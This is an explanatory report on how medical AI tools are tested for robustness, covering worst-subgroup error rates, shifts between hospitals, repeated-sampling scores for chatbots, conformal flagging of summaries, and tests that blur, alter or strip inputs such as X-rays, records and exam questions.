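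The result depends heavily on what information may be used to form Q. The X-ray tool is wrong for 8.5% of all patients. If Q can be any 10% of patients, it can include everyone the tool gets wrong plus another 1.5% of all patients, for whom it is right, giving an error rate of 85%. If Q may depend only on whether patients stand or lie in bed, the worst 10% is the patients in bed, with an error rate of 40%.

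| Share α | Worst error rate, any patients | Worst error rate, formed by the known groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 17% | 12% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 85% | 40% |

A subpopulation can also represent the patients of a possible future hospital. The worst 20% by the known groups consists of all the patients in bed and an equal number who can stand, the same mix as in the hospital where accuracy fell to 77.5%. The measure therefore predicts accuracy at that hospital without any data from it, if accuracy within each group stays the same.

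Li and colleagues suggest choosing α from the smallest group that matters. In the warfarin data, the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5%, so they would set α at 5%. A hospital can instead set the highest error rate it will accept and find the smallest α that keeps the error rate within that limit. For the X-ray tool, with subpopulations formed by the known groups and a limit of 20%, that α is about 23%. This means the tool stays within the limit as long as no more than about 43% of patients have their X-ray in bed.

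### Why some variables have to stay fixed

The 85% figure is arithmetically correct but hardly applies to any real hospital, because patients do not choose a hospital according to whether a tool will misread their X-rays. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, address this by having the user specify which variables may shift in distribution and which must stay distributed as they are in the full sample. Their method then searches within those limits for the subpopulation on which the tool performs worst.

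Their example is a model that diagnoses sepsis partly from laboratory tests. A reviewer might want to know what happens if doctors order a test more or less often for the same kinds of patients. When the researchers let all patient features shift, the worst subpopulation had a very different age distribution, so the result reflected changes in both the patients and doctors' habits. They therefore fixed demographics and disease status and let only test ordering vary.

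The model was trained on emergency department records from one hospital, and the method was checked against a second hospital in the same network. The hospitals had similar patients and similar rates of sepsis, but doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the first and 23% at the second. Among the 39% of patients at the first hospital for whom the model performed worst, doctors ordered the test for 23%. The model's estimated accuracy on these patients roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. The method also showed that accuracy fell as the link between having sepsis and getting the test weakened, so the model would do worse at hospitals where doctors test nearly everyone.

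This is encouraging, but it is one successful forecast. Accuracy is also a poor target when only 2.1% of patients have sepsis, so the match provides little information about missed cases.

Li and colleagues also dispute the statistics. Nobody can observe a patient's expected loss, only whether the tool was right, so both methods first predict the loss from patients' attributes and then average the highest predictions. Errors in the predictions can distort that average. Subbaswamy and colleagues add a correction for this, but Li and colleagues argue that it does not work and that its proof contains an error. If they are right, the method's confidence intervals may be wrong, although the reason for fixing some variables still holds.

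Neither method can test conditions that are absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency department records cannot reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never occur in an emergency department.

### Subgroups in medical imaging

Real differences between groups can be as large as those in the invented example. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. They compared groups by how often the models missed each of three diseases and how often the models wrongly gave sick patients the label "no finding". Gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

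The researchers also tried training methods meant to close such gaps. One gives more weight to the group where the model does worst, and another removes information about the patient's group from the network's internal representation of the image. These methods worked in Boston. For detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary training left a 20-point gap in miss rates between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40, and models trained with these methods closed it with a similar AUROC.

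The corrections did not reliably work at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five other collections of X-rays and examined 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient attribute. In five combinations, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were only weakly related. Overall AUROC carried over much better. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a developer's evidence of equal performance applies to its own patients, even if the tool's overall accuracy holds up.

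For example, one model trained on X-rays from Stanford to recognize images with no finding had almost no gap between men and women there. At a hospital in Boston, the share of sick patients it declared healthy rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' demographics had smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals, on average, than models with the smallest gaps at the original hospital. It is unclear whether choosing models this way also works for foundation models. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) adapted one such model in several ways without changing its core network. Features from the early layers contained the least information about race but produced the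 largest gaps between groups. The version with the best overall performance did not consistently have smaller gaps.

Another approach is to change the training data. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used image-generating models to add synthetic examples of underrepresented conditions and groups, and reported fairer results on shifted data (*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*).

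All of these studies depend on knowing which group each patient belongs to, but often nobody has recorded this or the developer does not report it. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, cite a review that found that fewer than 4% of FDA-approved AI devices came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% with results by age.

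Bissoto and colleagues had software search for groups instead. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 X-rays, and sorted the test images into 15 clusters by their visual features and the model's predictions. Across groups defined by recorded attributes, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% and sensitivity from 39% to 60%. Across the clusters, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% and sensitivity from 10% to 98%.

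The cluster with the lowest accuracy was distinguished mainly by the model having predicted an enlarged heart for most of its patients, so sensitivity was high, at 98%, and specificity was only 2%. This result is less alarming than it looks because, as with the 85% subpopulation, sorting patients partly by the model's own output helps to gather its errors in one place. A cluster of patients with tubes and other support devices is more worrying. The model's accuracy there was 91%, compared with 87% overall, but it found only 15% of the enlarged hearts. The devices may not be the reason, because sensitivity was 39% in another cluster with a similar description.

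The worst group can also depend on the measure. In the same study, accuracy was lower for Black patients (83%) than for White patients (87%), but sensitivity was higher (60% against 43%). A hospital that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model served Black patients worse, even though it missed a larger share of disease in White patients.

### Asking the same question again

An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, but a language model's answers to the same question usually vary because it picks each word partly at random. Two models with the same average accuracy can therefore differ in how consistently they answer correctly. Suppose one model always answers 90% of questions correctly and always gets the other 10% wrong, while another has a 90% chance of being right each time it answers any question. Both average 90%, but if each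 question is asked five times, the first model gets all five answers right for 90% of the questions and the second for only 59%.

Repeating a test a few times is not enough to show that a model is reliable. If a model gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time, three tries will miss the problem in 86% of cases. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) similarly concludes from its experiments that three or fewer samples are too few to infer reliability.

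For answers with a graded score, the usual measure is worst-of-k, the expected lowest score among k answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and nine answers score 0.8 and one scores 0.2. The average is 0.74. Half of the possible sets of five answers include the low score, so worst-of-5 is 0.5, midway between 0.2 and 0.8. Worst-of-10 is 0.2 because a set of all ten answers always includes the low score.

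HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, brought this measure to health questions. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that average scores had doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was a third lower, and models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied worst-of-k to 60 clinical cases with ten answers each. At k = 10, the score of the best model, MedGPT, fell by about a third, and the scores of Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two thirds.

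Newer models are better on average. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant as a substantial step forward in recognizing when someone may need urgent care and in asking for relevant context, two of the weaknesses in the survey. But in late 2026, even on easy questions, models were still much less likely to be right consistently than on a single try. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are simple for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. A single-try score near 100% is therefore weak evidence of consistency. The 86% does not predict how often a chatbot will contradict itself about a patient's symptoms, because the questions are not medical and the figure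 reflects changes in the question as well as repetition.

Asking a model the same question again and comparing the answers may expose random errors, but not a mistake the model makes every time. Both kinds of error are common. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of twelve models on data analysis, about half of the failures on data-science tasks recurred in all three runs, compared with about a third of the reasoning failures.

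Consistent answers to one input also do not show that a system is robust to varied data. A chatbot could give the same sound advice ten times and still fail when a patient describes the same symptoms in other words. *CARM* (2026), which uses worst-of-k on mathematics problems, warns against reading the measure as robustness to distribution shift.

### Declining to answer

A tool can lower its error rate by declining to answer some cases, but only if those cases are harder than average. Developers should report the error rate together with coverage, the share of cases the tool answers. If the X-ray tool declined every X-ray taken in bed, coverage would fall to 90% and the error rate among answered cases would fall from 8.5% to 5%. If it declined a random 10% of X-rays instead, coverage would be the same but the error rate would stay at 8.5%.

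At the hospital where half of the patients have their X-ray in bed, the more selective tool would still have an error rate of 5%, but its coverage would be only 50%. The shift in patients would cause missing answers instead of wrong ones. This is safer, because staff notice a missing answer, but the tool would not help the patients in bed. As in the Thai eye clinics, the benefit depends on what happens to the patients who get no answer.

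Conformal methods choose the cutoff for declining, or for warning a doctor, so that the error rate has a guaranteed limit. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, apply this to medical summaries written by a language model. A second model scores how well the source supports each sentence, and the system flags sentences with low scores for a clinician to check. A summary counts as a failure if it contains an unsupported sentence that the system did not flag. To keep the failure rate at or below a target r, the system tries cutoffs on n summaries with known errors and picks the one that flags the fewest sentences while satisfying

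(number of failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ r.

With 350 summaries and a target failure rate of 15%, at most 51 may fail. In rough outline, if one new summary is added to the 350 and every order of the 351 is equally likely, the new summary is no more likely than any other to be a failure. At most 52 of the 351 fail, even if the new one does, so its chance of failing is at most 14.8%. This guarantee holds even if the scoring model is inaccurate, though a poor scorer leads to more flags.

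The guarantee requires every order of the old and new summaries to be equally likely, an assumption called exchangeability. This holds if the summaries are random draws from the same source, but usually not if the hospital starts to summarize a different kind of record. The guarantee also applies only to the average failure rate. It would still hold if 10% of summaries came from complicated patients and 60% of those failed, as long as only 10% of the rest failed. Bedi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not apply to each document or subgroup separately.

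With a 15% target, a method that withheld whole summaries rejected between 28% and 84% of them, depending on the dataset and the rule, including many with no unsupported content. With the same target, a method that flagged individual sentences marked only 8% to 24% of sentences.

The researchers then deliberately violated the assumption by testing cutoffs on data unlike the data used to set them. A separate part of the system flags important content missing from a summary and is meant to miss at most 15% of omissions on average. When its cutoffs were set on one dataset and used on another, it stayed within that limit in 19 of 20 combinations and missed 15.5% in the other. For unsupported sentences, the researchers set the cutoff on short documents and tested it on long ones. The failure rate stayed within the target on four of five datasets, but it was 17.5% on one hospital system's discharge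 summaries, compared with 12.7% when the documents were split at random.

These violations are small, but they do not show that the guarantee holds when the data change. The omission cutoffs were already cautious, with losses of about 2% to 10% on their own datasets, and Bedi and colleagues attribute much of the successful transfer to this margin. The drawback of this caution is that the system had to show clinicians 62% to 72% of the source text on three of the datasets.

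The guarantee also depends on the labels, most of which came from another language model. When the researchers added label errors that matched the scoring model's mistakes, the failure rate on the discharge summaries rose to 27%. The omission loss on records of doctor-patient conversations was 6.7% using one clinician's labels and 21.0% using another's, although each had labeled only 15 documents.

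### The charge of pessimism

One objection to worst-case standards is that they would keep useful tools out of hospitals. Every imperfect tool has an error rate of 100% in some small enough subpopulation, and people would fail such a standard too. For their benchmark, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four people, working independently, had solved. All four were right on only 63% of these questions.

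Some groups are also harder to diagnose for reasons that developers cannot remove. Chest X-rays taken from front to back, as is usual for patients in bed, make the heart look larger, which makes it harder to tell whether the heart is enlarged. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that the worst case is difficult to define when the best achievable score differs between groups. It also found that none of the training methods it tested consistently improved on ordinary training, so developers may not be able to meet a demand for better worst-group performance by changing the training method alone.

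One argument for worst-case standards is that a tool's average accuracy can hide high error rates for some patients. Someone who has an X-ray in bed faces a 40% chance of error, however well the tool works for people who can stand. Li and colleagues connect their measure to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for arrangements that make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Xian and colleagues instead define group robustness by the gap between the best and worst groups, which a developer can close by making the tool worse for everyone else. Yang and colleagues warn that methods for enforcing equal error rates often have this effect. Making the tool worse for other groups would not improve a score based only on the worst group's accuracy.

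The unrestricted worst case is too pessimistic, because it describes the tool's errors more than any place where the tool might be used. This criticism is much weaker when the standard states which variables may shift and how small a subpopulation can be. A hospital could X-ray half of its patients in bed, and a buyer there would need to know about the 77.5% figure.

A fixed minimum for performance can still be too strict where the alternative to the tool is worse. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead compared their sepsis model with qSOFA, a simple bedside score, on the subpopulations where the model did worst. The model was significantly more accurate on all of them. This comparison was demanding because the researchers had picked those patients for the model's failures, not qSOFA's. If a tool beats existing care even on such patients, its poor worst-case score is a reason to improve it or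 add a warning, but not to withhold it. For the patients in bed, 60% accuracy would be a reason to reject the tool if radiologists reading the same X-rays were right 80% of the time, but a reason to use it if they were right only 50% of the time.

For chatbots, the worst-of-k score becomes more pessimistic as k, the number of answers sampled, increases. A patient who asks once receives only one answer, so worst-of-10 overstates the risk to that person. The average can understate it, because nine good answers can offset one terrible one. The share of answers that fall below a minimum standard of safety avoids both problems. For the model with nine answers at 0.8 and one at 0.2, and a minimum of 0.5, this share is 10%, however many times the evaluator asks.

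## Tests that alter the input

Tests that alter the input need no new patients or labels. For example, a hospital can check how well its tool handles blurred X-rays by blurring X-rays it already has, for which it knows the diagnoses, and running the tool again.

### From an alteration to a verdict

Suppose hospital A claims that its pneumonia tool's sensitivity drops by no more than 5 points when patients move during the X-ray. To test this, the hospital picks an alteration that imitates movement, such as motion blur, and applies it at five levels of severity to its 200 X-rays of patients with pneumonia. At each level, it counts how many X-rays the tool still flags.

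| Blur level | Pneumonias flagged | Sensitivity | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 90% | – |
| 1 | 180 | 90% | 0 |
| 2 | 178 | 89% | 1 |
| 3 | 174 | 87% | 3 |
| 4 | 162 | 81% | 9 |
| 5 | 140 | 70% | 20 |

The tool passes up to level 3 and fails above it, so whether it passes overall depends on how much blur the claim covers. If technicians at hospital A repeat any X-ray blurrier than level 3, the last two rows hardly matter. The hospital should also blur the X-rays of the 800 patients without pneumonia, because blur could cause false alarms too.

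Because the patients are the same in both versions, only the blur can explain the drop. Blurring is the intervention that Freiesleben and Grote write as do(M = m), applied to the image instead of the patient. Using the same patients also reduces the effect of chance. If blur makes the tool miss 10 of the 200 pneumonias that it found before, and nothing else changes, the 5-point drop is uncertain by about 3 points either way. A comparison of two different groups of 200 patients would be uncertain by about 6 points.

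Testers usually try many alterations and then average. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, a set of tests for medical foundation models, define the mean drop at severity s as

Δ(s) = (1/K) · Σ (M_clean − M_altered(p, s)),

where M is the score, K is the number of alterations and the sum runs over every alteration p. The average is convenient but can hide a failure. If blur costs a tool 1 point, noise costs nothing and a grid pattern costs 11, the mean drop is 4 points. That is within hospital A's tolerance, although the tool fails badly on grid patterns.

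### Does the correct answer stay the same?

The reasoning behind these tests is short:

1. The alteration leaves the correct answer as it was.
2. The system answers the original correctly and gives a different answer to the altered version.
3. Therefore, the system is wrong about the altered version.
4. If this happens more often than the tolerance allows, for an alteration that the claim covers, the system is not robust.

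The first step is the most open to dispute. Suppose the blur is strong enough to hide a small lung nodule. The patient still has the nodule, so in one sense the correct answer is unchanged, but a reader could now find it only by guessing. A miss is therefore not evidence of how well the system reads images. It still matters to a clinic that produces such images, because its patients' nodules will go unnoticed. The system's best response would be to decline to answer.

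Changing a patient's recorded sex or age is harder still, because the correct answer may change too. A change from "female, 25" to "male, 25" probably should not affect the reading of a broken wrist, but in a record of sudden abdominal pain, the same change rules out an ectopic pregnancy, so the system's answer should change. The altered record may also be unrealistic, because normal values for some blood tests differ between men and women and the tester has changed only the recorded sex.

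Flipping or rotating an image can change the correct answer. A photograph of a mole has no correct orientation, so its mirror image should get the same diagnosis. A mirrored chest X-ray, however, shows the heart on the wrong side, as in a real but rare condition. If the task is to outline a tumor, rotating the scan also rotates the correct outline, so the tester has to rotate the reference outline to match.

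### Using clinicians' judgment to choose the cases

Tests that alter the input can include a check that clinicians still see what they need. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) gave ten radiologists the same 720 breast screening exams at nine levels of blur, from none to severe. Each radiologist read each exam only once, at a randomly chosen level, because they might remember an exam they had already seen in a sharper version.

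Blur made radiologists worse at detecting cancers that appear as microcalcifications (tiny white specks of calcium), but it had almost no effect on their detection of soft tissue lesions, such as masses. Neural networks got worse at both. For soft tissue lesions, the networks got worse even though the evidence that radiologists use was still there. For microcalcifications, the blur had removed evidence, so a worse score does not clearly indicate a flaw in the networks. When the researchers pooled the two types, radiologists and networks seemed about equally robust. The study included only 62 breasts with cancer, so it could have missed a small effect on the radiologists.

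A second solution is to test the system only on changes that don't affect human judgment. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, developed such a test for recognizing cars in photographs. They showed people altered images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. They scored how much each alteration had changed the image, from 0 to 1, and found the score at which people's accuracy began to drop. For artificial frost, this was 0.84. The system must then be at least as accurate on frosted images up to that score as on the originals.

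A related rule requires the system's predictions to stay the same, which can be checked without labels. Both rules are strict. When Hu and colleagues added noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, dropped by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, and the drop could plausibly have been as large as 1.5. The network failed because the accuracy rule allows no drop, but it would have passed with a tolerance of 2 points.

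A hospital could not reuse these limits. The limit for frost was 0.61 in a collection of much smaller photographs, and a radiologist studies an image for far longer than a fifth of a second. A limit based on average accuracy also does not guarantee that every image within it is readable. The hospital could instead keep only the cases that clinicians read the same way before and after the alteration, but this would tend to remove faint and early disease. A tool could then pass the test on the remaining cases and still fail on the patients for whom doctors most want help.

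Both repairs use human perception as the standard, although a network might use real signs of disease that people cannot see. Makino and colleagues checked for this by also training networks on blurred images. For soft tissue lesions, these networks separated cancers from other cases about as well as networks that used sharp images. The fine detail was therefore unnecessary, and the original networks had failed mainly because blur was unfamiliar. For microcalcifications, training on blurred images helped only slightly, as one would expect if the blur had destroyed the evidence.

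### Changes within a distance and changes expected in use

Xian and colleagues contrast two ways of choosing alterations. In the first, which they call threat-based, the tester allows any altered input x′ whose mathematical distance from the original x is below a limit:

‖x′ − x‖ < ε.

The distance between an original image and its altered version could be the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels. For text, it could be the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. In a priority-based design, the tester instead chooses changes that are likely to occur in use, such as common scanner artifacts or misspelled drug names.

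A distance limit is precise, and software can search within it for the most damaging change, so it is suitable for studying attacks. But distance is a poor guide to medical meaning. Changing "15 mg" to "150 mg" adds one character and multiplies the dose by ten, while replacing "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" changes most of the characters but keeps the meaning. Xian and colleagues add that the altered inputs are not guaranteed to resemble real ones.

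Tests that use changes expected in practice are easier to defend to a clinician. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, links noise to poor light or sensor errors, and pixelation to the enlargement of images. But somebody has to think of each change beforehand, and few people would have listed an archive that stores one department's X-rays with black and white inverted, as at Mount Sinai. The two designs also overlap, since some realistic changes are small in distance. For a hospital buying a tool, expected changes are the better starting point because they make up most of the changes the tool will encounter.

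One of Xian and colleagues' robustness specifications is for a hypothetical assistant that drafts reports on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. The table gives six of the specification's ten entries, each with a test someone could build from it.

| Entry in the specification | Possible test | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in acquisition, contrast, cropping and resolution | Lower the resolution of stored scans | Same findings |
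| Common imaging artifacts | Add the ghost images that movement causes | Same findings, or a refusal if quality is too low |
| Paraphrases and typos in instructions | Reword the request | Same findings |
| Scanners from the four largest vendors | Collect scans from each vendor | Equally good reports |
| Order in time of signs of disease | Swap the dates of two scans | A different report, with a growing tumor now shrinking |
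| Off-topic requests and images that are not MRI scans | Submit a photograph | A refusal |

The other entries cover the major organs, specialized vocabulary, the spatial relations between parts of the body, and conversations of up to 15 turns that compare up to five images.

Only some of these tests alter the input in ways that should leave the answer unchanged, so an unchanged output cannot be the pass mark for all of them. The specification names modifiers and sketches a domain, but to be checkable it also needs a severity for the artifacts, a performance measure and a tolerance. For scans with as much movement as radiologists can tolerate, a complete entry might require the assistant to report at least 95% of the lesions it reports on clean scans and to refuse no more than 5% of scans. Without a limit on refusals, an assistant that refused every imperfect scan would pass.

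Few developers test in this way. In the survey of biomedical foundation models by Xian and colleagues, developers had tested only 5.9% of the models on shifted data, 3.9% on synthetic data and 9.8% on data from external sites. These percentages fit a total of 51 models, which would make the counts three, two and five. Developers relied on consistent scores across datasets for 33.3% of the models and had no robustness test for 31.4%.

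### Altered images

Cui and colleagues tested seven models with 40 alterations. Twelve, such as noise, blur and rotation, can be applied to any image. The other 28 imitate faults of a particular imaging technique, such as the streaks that metal causes in a CT scan. To make severity comparable across alterations, they defined it by SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Scores range from 0.90 to 0.98 at level 1, the mildest, and from 0.50 to 0.59 at level 5, the most severe. Software searched for the setting of each alteration that gave a score in the required range, though some alterations could not reach level 5.

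Changes with the same SSIM can do different amounts of clinical damage. SSIM averages similarity over small patches of the image, so erasing a nodule that covers 1% of an X-ray would still give a score of about 0.99. On this scale, that change is milder than level 1, although it removes the evidence for the diagnosis.

Two of the seven models outline structures such as tumors and polyps. Their score was the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. Altering the images lowered this score by an average of 0.025 when developers had retrained all of the model's parameters, and by 0.048 when they had used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. As the alterations became more severe, the average drop for LoRA grew from 0.028 to 0.065. Nine of the 15 most damaging alterations were specific to medical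 imaging, so tests designed for ordinary photographs would have missed them.

The other five models take both images and text. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, drew a correct box around the finding in 65.4% of clean images and 22.3% of altered ones. The scoring may be part of the reason this looks far worse than the results for outlining. A box counted as correct only if its overlap score was at least 0.5, so a small shift could turn a success into a failure, whereas a slightly shifted outline lost only a little of its score.

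On questions about images, the most accurate model was not the most robust. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 67.0% on clean images to 30.9% on altered ones, while GPT-4o mini's fell from 50.0% to about 44%. Cui and colleagues suggest that models are more robust when they have not been adapted to a task, but Gemini's result does not fit this explanation because it had not been adapted. Their drawing test cannot settle the question either, because every model that could do the task had been adapted with LoRA, which left no unadapted model for comparison.

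A small change in predicted probability can reverse a diagnosis when the probability is close to the decision threshold. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) built classifiers that matched dermatologists at telling melanomas from harmless moles. They then rotated and flipped the photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. The predicted probability of melanoma typically moved by only 1.4 percentage points, but these changes produced wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. This happened even though standard training already includes rotated and brightened copies.

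The study also compared artificial changes with the ordinary variation that arises when clinics photograph the same lesion several times in one session, from different angles or distances. In a set from a veterans' hospital, 24 of 79 lesions with repeated photographs (30%) received inconsistent answers, compared with 16 of 101 lesions (16%) when photographs were altered artificially. The two groups of lesions are not identical, but the comparison suggests that testing with a few simple alterations can underestimate the effect of ordinary variation. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, which added hairs, measuring scales and reflections to 500 photographs, accordingly presents its protocol as a controlled stress test, not a full model of how real photographs vary.

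### Altered records

Tests on patient records usually alter the input by deleting data. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) studied a score that predicts whether a patient on a general ward will die, have a cardiac arrest or need intensive care within six hours. Several of the researchers work for the score's maker, AITRICS. The score requires a patient's age and five vital signs, and also uses laboratory results and blood oxygen if they are available. When a result has never been recorded, the software fills in a normal value.

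One study used 6,039 hospital stays in South Korea. With all the recorded data, the model's AUROC was 0.918. Withholding the laboratory results and blood oxygen lowered it to 0.896, still well above the 0.797 of NEWS, a standard bedside score. *Mind the Missing* (2025) similarly reports that an intensive care model lost accuracy much more slowly when only laboratory results were missing than when vital signs were missing too.

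The drop of 0.022 is hard to interpret because deleting a result also removes the information that a doctor ordered the test. Results for lactate, a blood test, were missing for 83% of the patients who stayed stable but only 7% of those who got worse. To isolate this effect, Sim and colleagues trained one model on age and vital signs alone, and another on the same data plus whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results. Adding this information raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849.

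Filling in missing results can reduce a score's performance more than leaving them missing. In the study, replacing them with random values close to the average of the recorded ones lowered the AUROC from 0.918 to 0.883. With the threshold set to catch 80% of deteriorating patients, specificity fell from 85.5% to 78.3%. The recorded values came largely from patients doctors were already worried about, so the invented values probably made healthy patients look sicker than they were. If so, part of the drop was caused by the alteration rather than by a weakness in the score.

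None of these tests would catch the tool that always answers "healthy". To catch it, a tester can change a record so that the correct answer changes too. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) took the records of five intensive care patients who had survived with healthy readings. They changed vital signs such as blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate to critical values for 48 hours, and checked whether models that predict death in the hospital raised their estimates.

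When only one vital sign changed, three models recognized only 22% to 38% of the critical cases. One neural network estimated the risk of death at no more than 8% for patients with a body temperature below 34°C, far below its alarm threshold of 22%. In tests based on a scale of consciousness, logistic regression, a simple statistical model, responded more consistently to severe injuries than the neural networks.

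The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. Two doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 invented cases, and the researchers inferred the other labels from published healthy ranges. Patients who have one critical reading for two days while everything else stays normal must be rare, and "will die" is a crude label for someone at high risk. But a model whose estimate barely changes as blood sugar goes from normal to dangerous is failing to use information that any doctor would act on.

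### Are implausible tests useless?

Unrealistic inputs are even more common in tests of language models. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that altered the text or images given to such models, and asked whether a practicing clinician could plausibly have entered the same thing during routine work. Eleven studies used only plausible tests, 19 used only implausible ones, and three used both. Medical experts had taken part in 19 of the 33 studies, but just eight of those used only plausible tests.

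Chang and colleagues sorted the 19 implausible studies into three types.

| Type | Studies | Implausible example | Plausible counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misrepresentation | 15 | Asking the model to explain why a wrong answer is right | A mistake passed on at a shift change, which the user wants to clear up |
| Workflow violation | 3 | Replacing medical terms with an artificial masking symbol | A record that lists a result as "not documented" |
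| Attribute mutation | 1 | Swapping the patient's sex | Correcting a wrong entry in the record |

Both columns can include the same missing or false information, but they differ in whether it appears in a form that would occur in real work. Some of the classifications are debatable. One study that added small talk to medical exam questions counts as intentional misrepresentation, although patients and doctors often make small talk. The count of 11 therefore depends partly on the judgment of the two physicians who did the sorting.

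A test that uses inputs that never occur in practice can reveal how a system works, although its failure rate does not predict how often the system will fail in a clinic. Moving the printed text from one patient's X-ray to another's, which no hospital would do, gave the most direct evidence that COVID-19 models relied on the text. Swapping a patient's sex in the input can also show whether a model uses it. Makino and colleagues argue that, for this purpose, knowing exactly what information an alteration removes matters more than realism. Testing a model at another hospital is realistic, but so much changes at once that nobody can tell which change the model responded to.

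In one experiment, seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious regions on each image in 120 exams, and the researchers blurred either those regions or everything else, creating images that no imaging machine would produce. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the marked regions reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. This means much of the fine detail the networks relied on was in areas the radiologists had not marked as suspicious.

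Chang and colleagues accept that both kinds of test are needed. An implausible test can still mislead about how a model works, because the model may be reacting to how unusual the input is. If a chatbot's diagnosis changes when a masking symbol replaces the word "fever", the cause may be the missing word or the unfamiliar symbol. A tester can find out which by also masking a word irrelevant to the diagnosis. If the diagnosis changes just as often, the test has measured the effect of the symbol.

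## Language models given reworded, incomplete or misleading input

People write to a chatbot in their own words. They leave out symptoms, repeat false claims and play down what worries them, and the chatbot should still give sound advice. Many researchers test whether it does with exam questions, which come with an answer key. They change part of a question, such as the order of the options, and count how many answers the model still gets right. A change in the score may be due to a weakness in the model or in the exam.

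### Exam questions without their images

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that accept both text and images, including OpenAI's GPT-5. Each question paired a short case description with one or more images. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. A high score on the *JAMA* questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can read medical images.

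The researchers then selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed require the image. Guessing would give a score of 20%.

| Change to the 175 questions | GPT-5 with the image | GPT-5 without the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options in a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 still scored almost twice as high as chance. This does not make the model fragile, because the image held the evidence and the researchers had instructed the models to reply only with an option, when the best response was to decline. GPT-4o often refused anyway, which was probably the safest behavior, and got the lowest score, 3.4%. Scores rose by about 5 to 8 points when the researchers changed one wrong option to "Unknown", apparently because the models ruled that option out rather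 than using it to decline.

The 37.7% score without the image points to a flaw in the benchmark, because other clues reveal some of the answers. That score fell to 20% when the wrong options were irrelevant, so the clues must have come largely from the original options as a group. GPT-5 may have learned which of several similar diagnoses is usually right in such quizzes. It may also have seen the same group of options in its training text, since many of these questions are public. Either way, its 66.3% score is weaker evidence of skill with images than it seems.

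When the options were reordered, GPT-5 gave ten fewer correct answers out of 175 without the image and eight more with it. Both differences are small enough to be partly due to chance. Reordering did not lower GPT-5's accuracy when the image was present, as it would be in a clinic, although Gu and colleagues write that leading systems "flip answers under trivial prompt changes".

A further test comes closer to showing brittleness, because the models had all the information they needed. Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. Scores fell from 83.3% to 51.7% for GPT-5 and from 80.8% to 47.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that the models rely on learned links between images and answers. However, GPT-5 still gave the new right answer about half the time, and a model that ignored the images would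 have kept its old answers and scored close to zero. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the new images may be harder to interpret. Testing each new image with a question written for it would show how much of GPT-5's 32-point drop this explains.

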